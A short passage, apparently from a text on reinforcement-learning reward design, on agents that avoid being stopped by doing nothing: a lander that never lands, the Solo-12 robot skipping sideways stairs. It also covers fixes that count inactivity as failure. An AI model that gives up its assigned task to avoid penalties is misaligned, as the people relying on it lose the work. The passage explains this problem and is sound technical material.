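The lander that avoided the ground is the extreme case. It had no reward for landing, so $v$ was zero and no risk of being stopped was worth taking. Raising $v$ helps, but a robot with a real task reward may still give up some of that reward to avoid being stopped, as Solo-12 did when it did not attempt the sideways stairs.

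A designer can also treat inactivity as a failure, as CaRL does when a car stands still too long. Chane-Sane and colleagues similarly counted ignoring the speed command as a violation, and the Solo-12 robot then climbed the stairs more often.
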